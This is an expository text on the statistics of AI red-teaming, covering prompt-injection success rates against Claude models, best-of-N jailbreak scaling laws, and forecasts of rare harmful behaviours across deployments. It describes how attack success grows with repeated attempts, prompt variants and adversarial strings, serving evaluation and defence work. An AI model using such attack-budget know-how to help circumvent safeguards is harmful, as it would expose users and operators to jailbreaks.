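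Opus 5's computer-use result is a real example close to the lopsided set. Roughly 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54% doesn't match the observed rate in any of them.

The browser results for Sonnet 5 are close to the equal-rate prediction, but this is weak evidence that its scenarios have similar rates. The scenarios averaged only 0.09 successes each, so there were few repeat successes within a scenario. The formula and the true average differ only because of such repeats, so they nearly agree whenever repeats are rare.

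Comparing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 in the browser shows why both rates are worth having. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded four times as often per attempt, but they broke only two more scenarios. The share of successful attempts equals the share of scenarios broken multiplied by the average success rate within those scenarios, which is 8.5% times 43% for Opus 5 and 7.0% times 13% for Sonnet 5. Nearly all of the difference in per-attempt success comes from the success rate within broken scenarios. An attacker with ten tries would break about as many scenarios on either model, but an attacker with one try would succeed much more often against Opus 5.

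Even the fourfold gap is less certain than it looks. If all 1,290 attempts on each model were independent, the gap would be 4.7 standard errors. Accounting for clustering by scenario reduces it to between 1.8 and 2.5, depending on how the successes are divided among the broken scenarios. That range treats the two models' results as unrelated, but both models faced the same environments, so a scenario-by-scenario comparison could be more precise. Ten attempts are also too few to show that any one scenario has a low rate, since ten attempts without a success leave a 95% upper limit of 26%.

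The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on an older model. In a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Putting 4.7% into the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The formula may be a fair approximation at ten attempts, but at a hundred it misses most of the 37% of cases in which every attempt failed.

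### When a safeguard seems to break more scenarios

Anthropic also ran the coding test with probes, an extra layer that inspects what a tool returns before the agent acts on it and flags anything resembling an injected instruction. For Mythos 5, the probes lowered the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

The average rate can fall while the measured at-least-once rate rises. Here, roughly 36 successes spread over 8 scenarios became 33 spread over 11, so the average per broken scenario fell from 4.5 to 3.0. But the true at-least-once rate could rise only if the probes made at least one scenario easier to break, and it is hard to see how a filter would do that.

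Noise is enough to explain the Mythos 5 coding results. The evidence that the probes had an effect would be strongest if the same 8 scenarios broke in both runs and 3 more broke only with the probes. Even then, if the probes had no effect, each of those 3 changes would have been equally likely to go in either direction, and all 3 would go the same way a quarter of the time. If some of the original 8 held up in the second run, the evidence is weaker. The drop in successful attempts, from about 36 to 33, is no more convincing, so the results don't show that the probes helped or did harm.

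Opus 4.8 had a similar result in computer use. The probes cut successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8 out of 14, a change that means very little. Similarly, one computer-use rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% with probes on. The rise came from a single extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic calls it indistinguishable from noise.

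### Newer tables of the same kind

Anthropic corrects part of the July data and adds a harder test in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had found that its runs labeled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used thinking, so the table above omits those rows.

As in the deployed products, the September tests also had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer in place of the newer one when a classifier flagged a request as related to hacking. The original Shade attacker succeeded in 2.68% of coding attempts on Opus 5 and broke 27 of 40 scenarios, compared with 0.56% and 13 scenarios in July. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. On Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and broke 31 of 40 scenarios, with Opus 4.8 answering 95% of the requests. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. These averages therefore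 combine results from two models as well as 40 scenarios, and the classifier determines which model answers each request.

Gray Swan also trained a stronger Shade attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5 and broke all 40 scenarios. With probes, the attempt-level rate fell fivefold to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. A scenario with a 2% success rate per attempt has a 98% chance of breaking within 200 attempts, so the scenario count can hardly improve at these attempt-level rates. Sonnet 5, with thinking and without probes, had a much lower attempt-level rate of 19.47%, yet the attacker still broke 36 scenarios.

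The narrow gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in the browser widened on a revised set of 110 environments, again with 10 attempts each. Opus 5 had a rate of 2.09% with 7 scenarios broken, and Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.28% with 2 broken. In computer use, Fable 5.1 had two successes across two scenarios, while Opus 5 had five successes in one scenario, so the two measures rank these models in opposite orders. With so few successes, both rankings are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

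Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

### When attempts affect one another

The rate can also vary within a single prompt, when attempts share a hidden condition such as a tool outage or an earlier conversation that stays in the model's context. Jensen's inequality then applies to conditions instead of prompts, so the true at-least-once rate can't exceed the formula's value for the average rate. If a model always misbehaves on a prompt under one condition in a hundred, and never otherwise, that prompt has the same average and at-least-once rates as the lopsided set.

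Attempts that share a conversation can also affect each other. If each new attempt continues the same chat, the model's context includes its earlier refusals, which may make another refusal more likely or may give the user something to argue with. Whether the net effect raises or lowers the chance of the behavior has to be measured. To estimate the formula's q_k, an evaluator should start every attempt from the same clean context.

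If a cache returns each of 20 fresh answers ten times, the evaluator has 200 outputs but only 20 independent draws. At a per-sample rate of 1%, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is 18%, compared with 87% for 200 independent draws.

But identical text does not prove that an answer came from a cache. A model may well give the same one-line refusal in 180 of 200 independent attempts, and each is a valid clean sample. Deleting the repeats would leave 21 distinct answers, and two hits would look like a rate of 9.5% instead of 1%. The evaluator has to check how the system produced the outputs before deleting any.

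Greedy decoding gives the same output every time for an unchanged prompt, apart from the effects of small numerical differences in the computation, so any variety must come from the input. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, varied the input without changing its text, since the same text can usually be split into tokens in many ways. They gave the model k different tokenizations of each problem, decoded each one greedily, and counted the problem as solved if any of the k answers was right. Each tokenization always gives the same result, so the per-sample rate for a problem is the share of tokenizations that succeed.

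This method could do worse than ordinary random sampling on easy problems, but it solved some programming tasks that ordinary sampling had missed. When ordinary sampling has a success rate near zero on a task, more attempts of the same kind help very little, so a method with a lower average rate can still increase the number of tasks solved at least once.

An attacker that adapts creates another kind of dependence between attempts. How far this applies to the Shade results depends on when the attacker learned. For the coding test, Anthropic says that Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The attacker had therefore already adapted to the scenarios but did not learn from the new model's refusals during the 200 attempts, so its results measure how well old attacks transfer.

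Real attackers may succeed less often than the test suggests. Anthropic notes that they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Detection can lower the at-least-once rate considerably. If each attempt has a 0.56% chance of success, an attacker who can make 200 attempts without being blocked has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker blocked, that falls to 34%.

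An evaluator can check whether the attempts were independent by looking at the order of the successes, which a total such as "15 successes in 200 attempts" omits. If the rate is constant and the attempts are independent, every arrangement of the 15 successes among the 200 positions is equally likely. The evaluator can shuffle the recorded order many times and count how often the successes bunch together as tightly as they did in the real order. Successes clustered near the end suggest that the attacker is learning, and a single unbroken run suggests a shared condition such as a tool failure. The test can't detect a condition that affects all 200 attempts, because there are no unaffected attempts to compare them with. To catch such a condition, the evaluator has to repeat the attempts in separate sessions or on different days.

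## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Measured attack curves, which plot the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once against the number of attempts, tend to look alike. This is a little surprising, because sets of prompts with the same average per-sample rate can have very different at-least-once rates. The curves are often smooth enough to forecast from their early part, so an evaluator could run a hundred attempts per request and predict the result of a thousand or ten thousand. How far to trust such a forecast depends on why the curve has its shape, which researchers still disagree about.

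### The best-of-N experiment

Much of the data behind this debate comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and sent each one to a model repeatedly, making small random changes to its surface form each time, until a judge flagged an answer as harmful or they reached a set number of attempts. The limit per request was 10,000 attempts for text and, in most runs, 7,200 for images and speech. Even a good judge makes some mistakes over that many answers, so the researchers also read every flagged answer themselves.

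With the full text budget, the attack succeeded on 89% of the requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain wording succeeded on one of the 159 requests (0.6%) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now long out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but later work builds on the shape of the curves.

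Much of the effect came from the random changes. With 500 text attempts, the attack succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the unchanged wording 500 times, depending on the model. It also worked at temperature zero, though usually somewhat less well. But few of the altered prompts worked reliably. When the researchers sent successful ones again, they worked only 30% of the time on average for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. Each attempt therefore involves two random draws, one of a variant of the prompt and one of an answer. Below, the per-sample rate p of a request is the chance of success when both are drawn anew.

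For most models, the averaged results fell close to a straight line when Hughes and colleagues plotted the logarithm of −log(ASR) against the logarithm of N, the number of attempts. Such a line corresponds to the formula

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

where ASR is the share of requests broken, a sets the level and b the steepness. When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests still unbroken. The formula then describes a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor.

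The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the final success rate. The forecasts for text at 10,000 attempts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and the average error across text, images and audio was 4.6 points. For models with high final success rates, the forecasts were consistently too low.

Attack success can grow slowly with more attempts, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack broke 41% of the requests within 100 attempts. If every request had the same success rate per attempt, it would have broken 99.5% of them within 1,000, but it had broken only 78% after 10,000. A line through the two measured points, plotted on the researchers' scales, reaches 95% at about three million attempts.

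### Where the power law comes from

The slow decline that Schaeffer and colleagues found appears only in the average over requests, not for any single request. They also worked out which distributions of rates make that decline follow a power law.

Suppose that, near zero, the density of rates across requests has the form C p^(α−1), where C and α are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is about e^(−kp), so the average unbroken share after many attempts is

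average of (1 − p)^k ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) C p^(α−1) dp

= C k^(−α) ∫ e^(−u) u^(α−1) du = C Γ(α) k^(−α)

The second line substitutes u = kp. The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(α), which doesn't depend on k, so the unbroken share falls as k^(−α). The shape of the distribution away from zero doesn't affect this result, because e^(−kp) is negligible for any request whose rate is well above 1/k.

The requests for which all k attempts fail are mostly those with per-attempt success rates below about 1/k. If the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, the share of requests in that range is proportional to (1/k)^α. Ten times as many attempts therefore divide the share of unbroken requests by 10 when α is 1 and the density is flat near zero, but only by about 2.5 when α is 0.4 and the density rises steeply as p approaches zero.

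Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If the unbroken share follows a power law with exponent b for large k, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1). The exponent therefore reflects how common very hard requests are and depends very little on how the model responds to a typical one.

The exponent also depends on the test set as well as the model, so a different selection of requests could give the same model a different exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks produce power laws partly because their designers choose items with a spread of difficulty, and partly because tidy patterns attract more research attention. Data from Hughes and colleagues fit the first explanation. Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

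### When the curve has another shape

The derivation needs a particular density near zero, and other distributions of rates lead to other endings.

| Rates near zero | Unbroken share after many attempts |
|---|---|
| Density like p^(α−1) | Falls as k^(−α) |
| No rate below a minimum p_min | Falls at least as fast as (1 − p_min)^k |
| A share z of requests at exactly zero | Levels off at z |
| A finite set of P requests, with one hardest at p_min | Ends as (1 − p_min)^k / P |

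Llama 3 8B seems to fit the second row. Its attack success rate rose faster than any power law, which Schaeffer and colleagues attribute to every request having succeeded within the sampling budget, leaving no tail of very hard requests. Whether every request succeeded may depend on whose labels one uses. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% for an undefended Llama 8B model after human review, so a few of the apparent successes were probably judge errors.

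Plateaus are hard to confirm, because no number of failed attempts can distinguish a rate of zero from one too small to observe. They can also be artifacts of how the attacks were run. In the 2024 data, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N, and Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their own procedure. They stopped attacking a request once the judge marked an answer as a success. If a human later rejected that answer, they counted the request as unbroken, even though it had never received its remaining attempts.

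The last row applies to every real test in which all the requests are breakable. The average over P requests is a sum of P exponentials, and the term for the hardest request dominates once k is large enough. A power law measured on 159 requests must therefore eventually become an exponential, even if the power law continues forever in the population the requests come from.

### Forecasting with a Beta distribution

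To turn this theory into a forecast, an evaluator has to estimate the distribution of rates from a limited number of samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the rates follow a Beta distribution. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), so α controls the density near zero and β the density near one. The mean rate is α/(α + β), and the average unbroken share has an exact formula:

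1 − average q_k = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + k)] ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] k^(−α)

The approximation holds for large k and is the power law again.

For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the mean rate is 9.1%. The second column of the table shows the average at-least-once rate under this distribution, and the third shows what it would be if every request had the mean rate.

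| Attempts (k) | Beta distribution, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | Every request at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | above 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | above 99.99% |

About 30% of the requests in this distribution have per-attempt success rates below 1%, and these make up most of the requests with no success after 100 attempts. The 12% with rates below 0.1% make up most of those with no success after 1,000. The first attempt at a randomly chosen request succeeds 9.1% of the time, but if the first 100 attempts have failed, the next one succeeds only 0.38% of the time, because a request with 100 failures probably has a low success rate.

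The example also shows that the plot used in the 2024 study can look straighter than the underlying curve. The unbroken share falls by a factor of 1.5 between 1 and 10 attempts, 2.2 between 10 and 100, and 2.5 for each tenfold increase after that, so it follows a power law only from about 100 attempts. The study plots −log(ASR), which falls by factors of 2.7, 2.9, 2.7 and 2.6 over the same ranges and so looks like a power law from the first attempt.

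To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each request and count the successes. If the rates follow a Beta distribution, the counts follow a beta-binomial distribution, so they choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. Unlike the plug-in estimate, this method doesn't set the rate to zero for a request with no successes.

In the simulation, with 159 requests, estimates from 50 attempts per request were nearly as precise as those from 1,000. By 50 attempts, the number of requests limits the precision, so adding requests would help more than adding attempts.

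The forecast that worked best in most of their tests uses only α from the fit and takes the level of the curve from a direct measurement. If q_n is the average at-least-once rate measured at n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

q_N ≈ 1 − (1 − q_n)(n/N)^α

In the example above, q_100 is 73.6%, and (100/1,000)^0.4 is 0.398. The forecast unbroken share is therefore 26.4% × 0.398, or 10.5%, which gives a q_1,000 of 89.5%. The exact value is 89.4%.

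Anchoring the curve in this way makes short forecasts forgiving. If the evaluator had estimated α as 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts would have been 86.8% or 91.7%. The same errors matter much more when the question is how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of the requests. The answer is about 6,400 attempts for an α of 0.4, but 25,600 for 0.3 and 2,800 for 0.5. A small α means slow growth and a large budget. (Feng and colleagues get this the wrong way round in their comment on the formula, although the formula itself is correct.)

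The main test covered three attacks, two models and two judges on the 159 HarmBench requests. From 100 attempts per request, the anchored formula predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average of the plug-in estimates was off by 12.04 points.

That baseline is easy to beat because it treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, so its forecast can never exceed the share already broken. But the anchored formula also did better than a straight-line fit like the one from 2024. The anchored formula's largest error was 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it forecast 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%. With only 40 of the requests available, its average error rose to 2.9 points.

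The method computes a confidence interval for the forecast by varying α within its own confidence interval. It treats the measured q_n as exact, so the forecast's interval is too narrow whenever q_n is uncertain.

### Attacks that change places

Because success depends on α, the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared the random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attack prompts, using GPT-4.1-mini as the target. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one attempt per request. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and the gap then widened. At 200 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 83% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 67%. At 1,000, the rates were 93% and 75%.

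The attack with the higher mean success rate leads at first, but its later results depend on how many requests it almost never works on. For example, if one attack always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, and another works 5% of the time on every request, the first leads through six attempts. With seven attempts, the second is expected to succeed at least once on 30.2% of requests, slightly more than the first.

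A defender who compares attacks by their success rates at one attempt can therefore mistake the wrong one for the main threat. The same applies to comparing models or defenses.

### Problems with fitting a straight line

Kazdan and colleagues list several reasons to distrust a straight-line fit, the simplest way to extend a curve. One is that the points on the line depend on each other, because an evaluator normally computes the estimates for all values of k from the same samples. For a single prompt with mixed results, the estimate at one k determines all the others. A fit to a hundred points can therefore look far more certain than the data justify.

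The points also differ greatly in precision, but an ordinary regression weights them equally. For a prompt with a 1% rate and 100 samples, the standard error is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 percentage points at k = 100. The points at the largest k are the noisiest, and they are also nearest to the region the evaluator wants to forecast.

The other two problems are that the rates may not produce a power law at all, and that a power law may emerge only at values of k beyond the data. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is 0.8k^(−0.6) + 0.1k^(−0.1). The first term is larger for small k, but the second falls more slowly and eventually becomes larger. A power law fitted to the values at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 1.9% of requests will remain unbroken after 10,000, but the true figure is 4.3%.

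In experiments by Kazdan and colleagues, line fits often predicted success rates above 100%. The 2024 study's formula can't do this, since aN^(−b) is always positive and the ASR it implies is always below 1. The regression Kazdan and colleagues write down takes the logarithm of the success rate only once, which makes the success rate a power of k that can exceed 1 as k grows. The impossible forecasts are therefore a problem only for that version of the method, while the objections about shared samples and unequal precision apply to both.

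Their alternative combines the same beta-binomial fit with their rule of always sampling the prompt that looks hardest. This is the prompt with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, the one among them with the fewest attempts. The fit can handle such uneven sampling because it uses each prompt's own success and attempt counts.

They tested the method on programming problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per item as the reference. Across the three sets, its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts were the closest to the reference. An earlier method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which also fits a distribution but sorts the estimated rates into bins first, consistently gave forecasts that were too low at large k. (Several researchers worked on both papers.)

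It is less clear how much the uneven sampling helps. Kazdan and colleagues say they could hardly isolate its benefit on the real data. In simulations, it helped most when a few prompts were very hard and the rest were easy, for instance when one prompt had a rate of 0.01% and the others had rates between 10% and 30%.

The rule also assumes that every prompt can succeed eventually. If one prompt has a rate of exactly zero, all remaining samples will go to it once every other prompt has succeeded. More data can't correct a wrong assumption about the distribution, because the forecast converges to the value implied by the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may differ from the true value.

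### Does the exponent stay constant?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent keeps rising, whereas a Beta distribution implies that it settles at α. The experiments used 400 harmful requests and open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In most experiments, Biroli created variants by adding random noise to a model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the text. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of leveling off.

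Biroli proposes that the rates are approximately log-normal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. Near zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution. The exponent then grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts.

With values fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli's approximate formula predicts that attacks will still have failed on about 37% of requests after 100 attempts, 7% after 1,000 and 0.4% after 10,000. This share falls by a factor of about 5 with the first tenfold increase in attempts and about 17 with the second, whereas under a power law it would fall by the same factor each time.

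The early part of the measured rise is consistent with a Beta distribution. In the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the exponent is also only 0.11 between the first and second attempts, and it approaches 0.4 only after about 100 attempts. The two theories differ in what happens afterward, so forecasts are a better test.

Biroli fitted both distributions to data from up to 100 variants per request and extrapolated them to 10,000. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the log-normal forecast of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 and the Beta forecast by a factor of 1.9. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the factors were 1.2 and 1.7. Biroli's main judge flagged many harmless answers, but the log-normal model was still more accurate with a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

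How much this matters depends on the model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the two forecasts are equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By then the average unbroken share is below 0.1%, so in a set of 400 requests the forecasts disagree about less than half a request. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the forecasts diverge within a few hundred attempts, while a substantial share of requests is still unbroken, so the difference would show in an ordinary attack success rate.

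The older results also tend to support this. If hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, power-law forecasts of attack success should be too low, and Hughes and colleagues found this for models with high final success rates. They also noticed that the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly below the fitted line, meaning that attacks succeeded faster than predicted. In Feng and colleagues' main test, nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The errors were mostly small, though, because the forecasts extended only ten times beyond the data. A Beta distribution can be slightly wrong near zero and still forecast well over that range.

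### Variants and completions

Biroli also separates two kinds of repetition that a single count of attempts merges. An attacker can create N variants of a request and draw M answers to each. If p_v is the success rate for one particular variant, the at-least-once rate for the request is

q(N, M) = 1 − [average over variants of (1 − p_v)^M]^N

With M = 1, only the average of p_v matters, and the formula reduces to the usual one. With larger M, differences between variants also matter, for the same reason that differences between prompts did before. Suppose half of all variants never work and the other half work 20% of the time, for an average rate of 10%. Ten variants with one answer each give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten answers to a single variant give only 45%, because half the time the attacker has picked a variant that never works.

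In Biroli's model, another answer to the same variant helps about as much as a new variant while M is small, but further answers then bring diminishing returns. A published result that reports "100 attempts" is therefore incomplete unless it states how many different prompts were used. An evaluator who draws 100 answers to one fixed attack prompt has measured that prompt's q_100, which may be far below what 100 new variants would achieve.

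### An exponential ending

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from the power law. Without an attack, or with a weak one, they find that the unbroken share falls as a power of k. When they add an adversarial string to the request, which they call prompt injection, it falls faster on some models:

unbroken share ≈ C k^(−ν) e^(−μk)

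Their explanation is that a strong attack gives every request some minimum chance of success. The safest request then survives one attempt with probability e^(−μ), which is below 1, and k attempts with probability e^(−μk). If some requests remain almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the ordinary power law returns. They saw a clear bend in the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack, while the curve for a stronger model from OpenAI stayed roughly straight.

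The mathematics is sound, but a finite test set produces the same exponential fall even if the wider population has no minimum rate. Biroli offers this as the more likely explanation and checked it by recomputing the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request was nearly the only one left, then fell exponentially. The fall began later in larger subsets. If the population had a true minimum rate, the starting point of the fall should stop shifting once the set was large enough to include requests near that minimum.

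A finite test set could also explain why stronger attacks seem to cause the bend. If an attack raises the success rate of every request, the final exponential part of the curve starts at a smaller k, perhaps within the range the experiment covers. Both accounts are compatible with the curve bending for a weaker model but not for a stronger one. Repeating the subset test on the models and attacks Halder and colleagues used would help distinguish the two accounts.

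If the minimum is real, users of the forecasts can conclude that an attacker with enough attempts will break any request of that kind, including untested ones. If it comes from the test set, the exponential ending describes only the hardest request in that set, and some untested requests may be much harder.

### When one Beta distribution does not fit

Some attacks succeed on nearly every attempt for some requests and rarely or never for the rest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this pattern in a repeated attack on three defended models, with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. They modelled the per-request success rates with a Beta distribution plus a share of requests at exactly zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted curve gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67.0%. Even the curve's forecast for 1,000 attempts, 64.5%, was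 below the rate measured at 100.

Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusion about larger budgets from the model because it failed to reproduce the data it was fitted to. They had estimated the parameters by matching averages and spreads, not by maximum likelihood, so the result doesn't show that Feng and colleagues' method would be off by as much. Anchoring the curve at the measured 67.0% would also have prevented a forecast below that level, but it would not have corrected the exponent. A Beta distribution has only two parameters, so when many requests are very easy, they affect the estimate of α, which is supposed to describe the hard ones.

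*Few Trials, Many Metrics* uses a more flexible option, a mixture of Beta distributions. It fits between one and four components and chooses the number with a statistical criterion that penalizes each extra parameter. From 5 attempts per question, the method estimated the chance that all of 60 attempts succeed and the at-least-once rate averaged over every k up to 60. The average error was 1.4 percentage points on sets from a benchmark of 3,600 science questions, compared with 13.7 for a plug-in method. On sets of 30 competition problems, it was 4.8 points, compared with 12.9.

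Those tests used reasoning questions rather than attacks, and they provide little evidence about data with two peaks. On the science questions with 5 attempts each, the criterion always selected a single Beta distribution, so the improvement there came just from modeling the spread of rates. The paper also recommends the direct subset estimator whenever the evaluator has at least k samples per prompt.

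An evaluator with 100 attempts per request can catch failures like the one on Llama-3.1-8B by fitting the distribution to the first 10 attempts, forecasting the result at 100 and comparing it with the direct estimate. Passing this check is encouraging, but a forecast to 1,000 attempts depends on a different part of the distribution. The increase in attack success from 10 to 100 attempts comes mostly from requests with per-attempt success rates between about 1% and 10%. The increase from 100 to 1,000 depends on requests with rates between about 0.1% and 1%, most of which will have produced one success or none in the data.

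## Behaviors too rare to observe, and forecasts for a whole deployment

So far, k has mostly counted repeated attempts at one prompt, as when an attacker keeps asking for the same thing. But a company that runs a chatbot may receive a million messages in a day, nearly all different, and the model answers each one once. The company usually wants to know the chance that at least one of those answers shows the behavior.

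### One answer to each of many prompts

If prompt i has a per-sample rate p_i and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one hit in n answers is

aggregate risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

where ∏ stands for the product over all n prompts. The name "aggregate risk" comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If every prompt has the same rate, the formula reduces to the one for q_k, with n in place of k.

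When all the rates are small, the product is close to e^(−Σp_i), so the aggregate risk depends on the sum of the rates, which a few large rates can dominate. Suppose that, out of a million prompts, ten have a rate of 10% and the rest have a rate of one in 100 million. The ten high-rate prompts alone give a 65% chance of at least one hit, compared with 1% for all the others combined.

For prompts drawn at random from a fixed population, the aggregate risk can be calculated from the mean rate and the number of prompts. But most of that mean may come from prompts so rare that a small test set will usually contain none of them. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 50% chance of producing the behavior and the rest have a chance of one in 100 million. Over 100,000 messages, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is 39%. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no high-rate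 prompts. In that case, the evaluator would predict a risk of 0.1%, even after measuring every rate in the test set perfectly.

### A forecast from the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues try to infer the unseen part of the distribution from the worst prompts in the test set. They first measure each test prompt's per-sample rate, which they call its elicitation probability. This is far more informative than a single yes-or-no verdict. Two jailbreaks that both fail when tried once may have rates of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and only the first is a concern at scale.

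They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n prompts:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest per-sample rate among the n prompts
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%
- the aggregate risk defined above

All three depend on the upper end of the distribution of rates. If T(n) is the rate that only one prompt in n reaches, the worst of n prompts should have a rate near T(n). The behavior frequency is 1/n for the n at which T(n) equals the threshold. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, taking the rates of ordinary prompts from the test set and those of the rarest prompts from the forecast.

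To extend T(n) beyond the test set, they convert each rate into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. With natural logarithms, it is −2.6 for a rate of one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. They take the ten highest scores and, for each, the share of test prompts that score at least as high. Then they fit a straight line by least squares:

log(share of prompts scoring at least s) = a × s + b

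The slope a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score of the one-in-n prompt, s = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this score back into a rate gives

−log T(n) = C n^(−β)

where β is −1/a and C is e^(b/a). Hughes and colleagues fitted a formula of the same shape to attack success, but there the left side contained the share of requests broken after N attempts at each. Here it contains the rate of a single very bad prompt.

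Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest rate is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. Going from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1% then multiplies −log p by two thirds, and the extrapolation assumes that every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts does the same.

| Number of prompts (n) | Rate of the one-in-n prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
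| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

If all the rates followed this curve, the aggregate risk over 100,000 prompts would be about 10%, and the ten worst prompts would contribute more than half of it. But even the worst prompt would elicit the behavior less than 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt has a high rate.

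The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends toward one of three families of distribution. In the Gumbel family, the share of draws above s is 1 − exp(−e^(−(s−μ)/σ)), where μ and σ are constants. For large s this is almost exactly e^(−(s−μ)/σ), so its logarithm is a straight line in s.

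The theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies, and the paper's argument for the Gumbel is a loose analogy with how a model's loss falls with more training. A straight line is also a stronger assumption than a Gumbel limit. The highest of many draws from a normal distribution also tends toward a Gumbel, but the logarithm of the share above s curves downward. A line fitted to that curve would forecast rates that are too high, and the error would grow with the length of the forecast. The formula's worst rate also approaches 100% as n increases, so it can't describe a model whose safeguards keep every rate below some ceiling.

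### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers split these into small test sets and large simulated deployments, and checked the forecasts on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal curve to all the scores in the test set, rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

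| Quantity | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Error, line through the top ten | Error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 100 to 1,000 | up to 100,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

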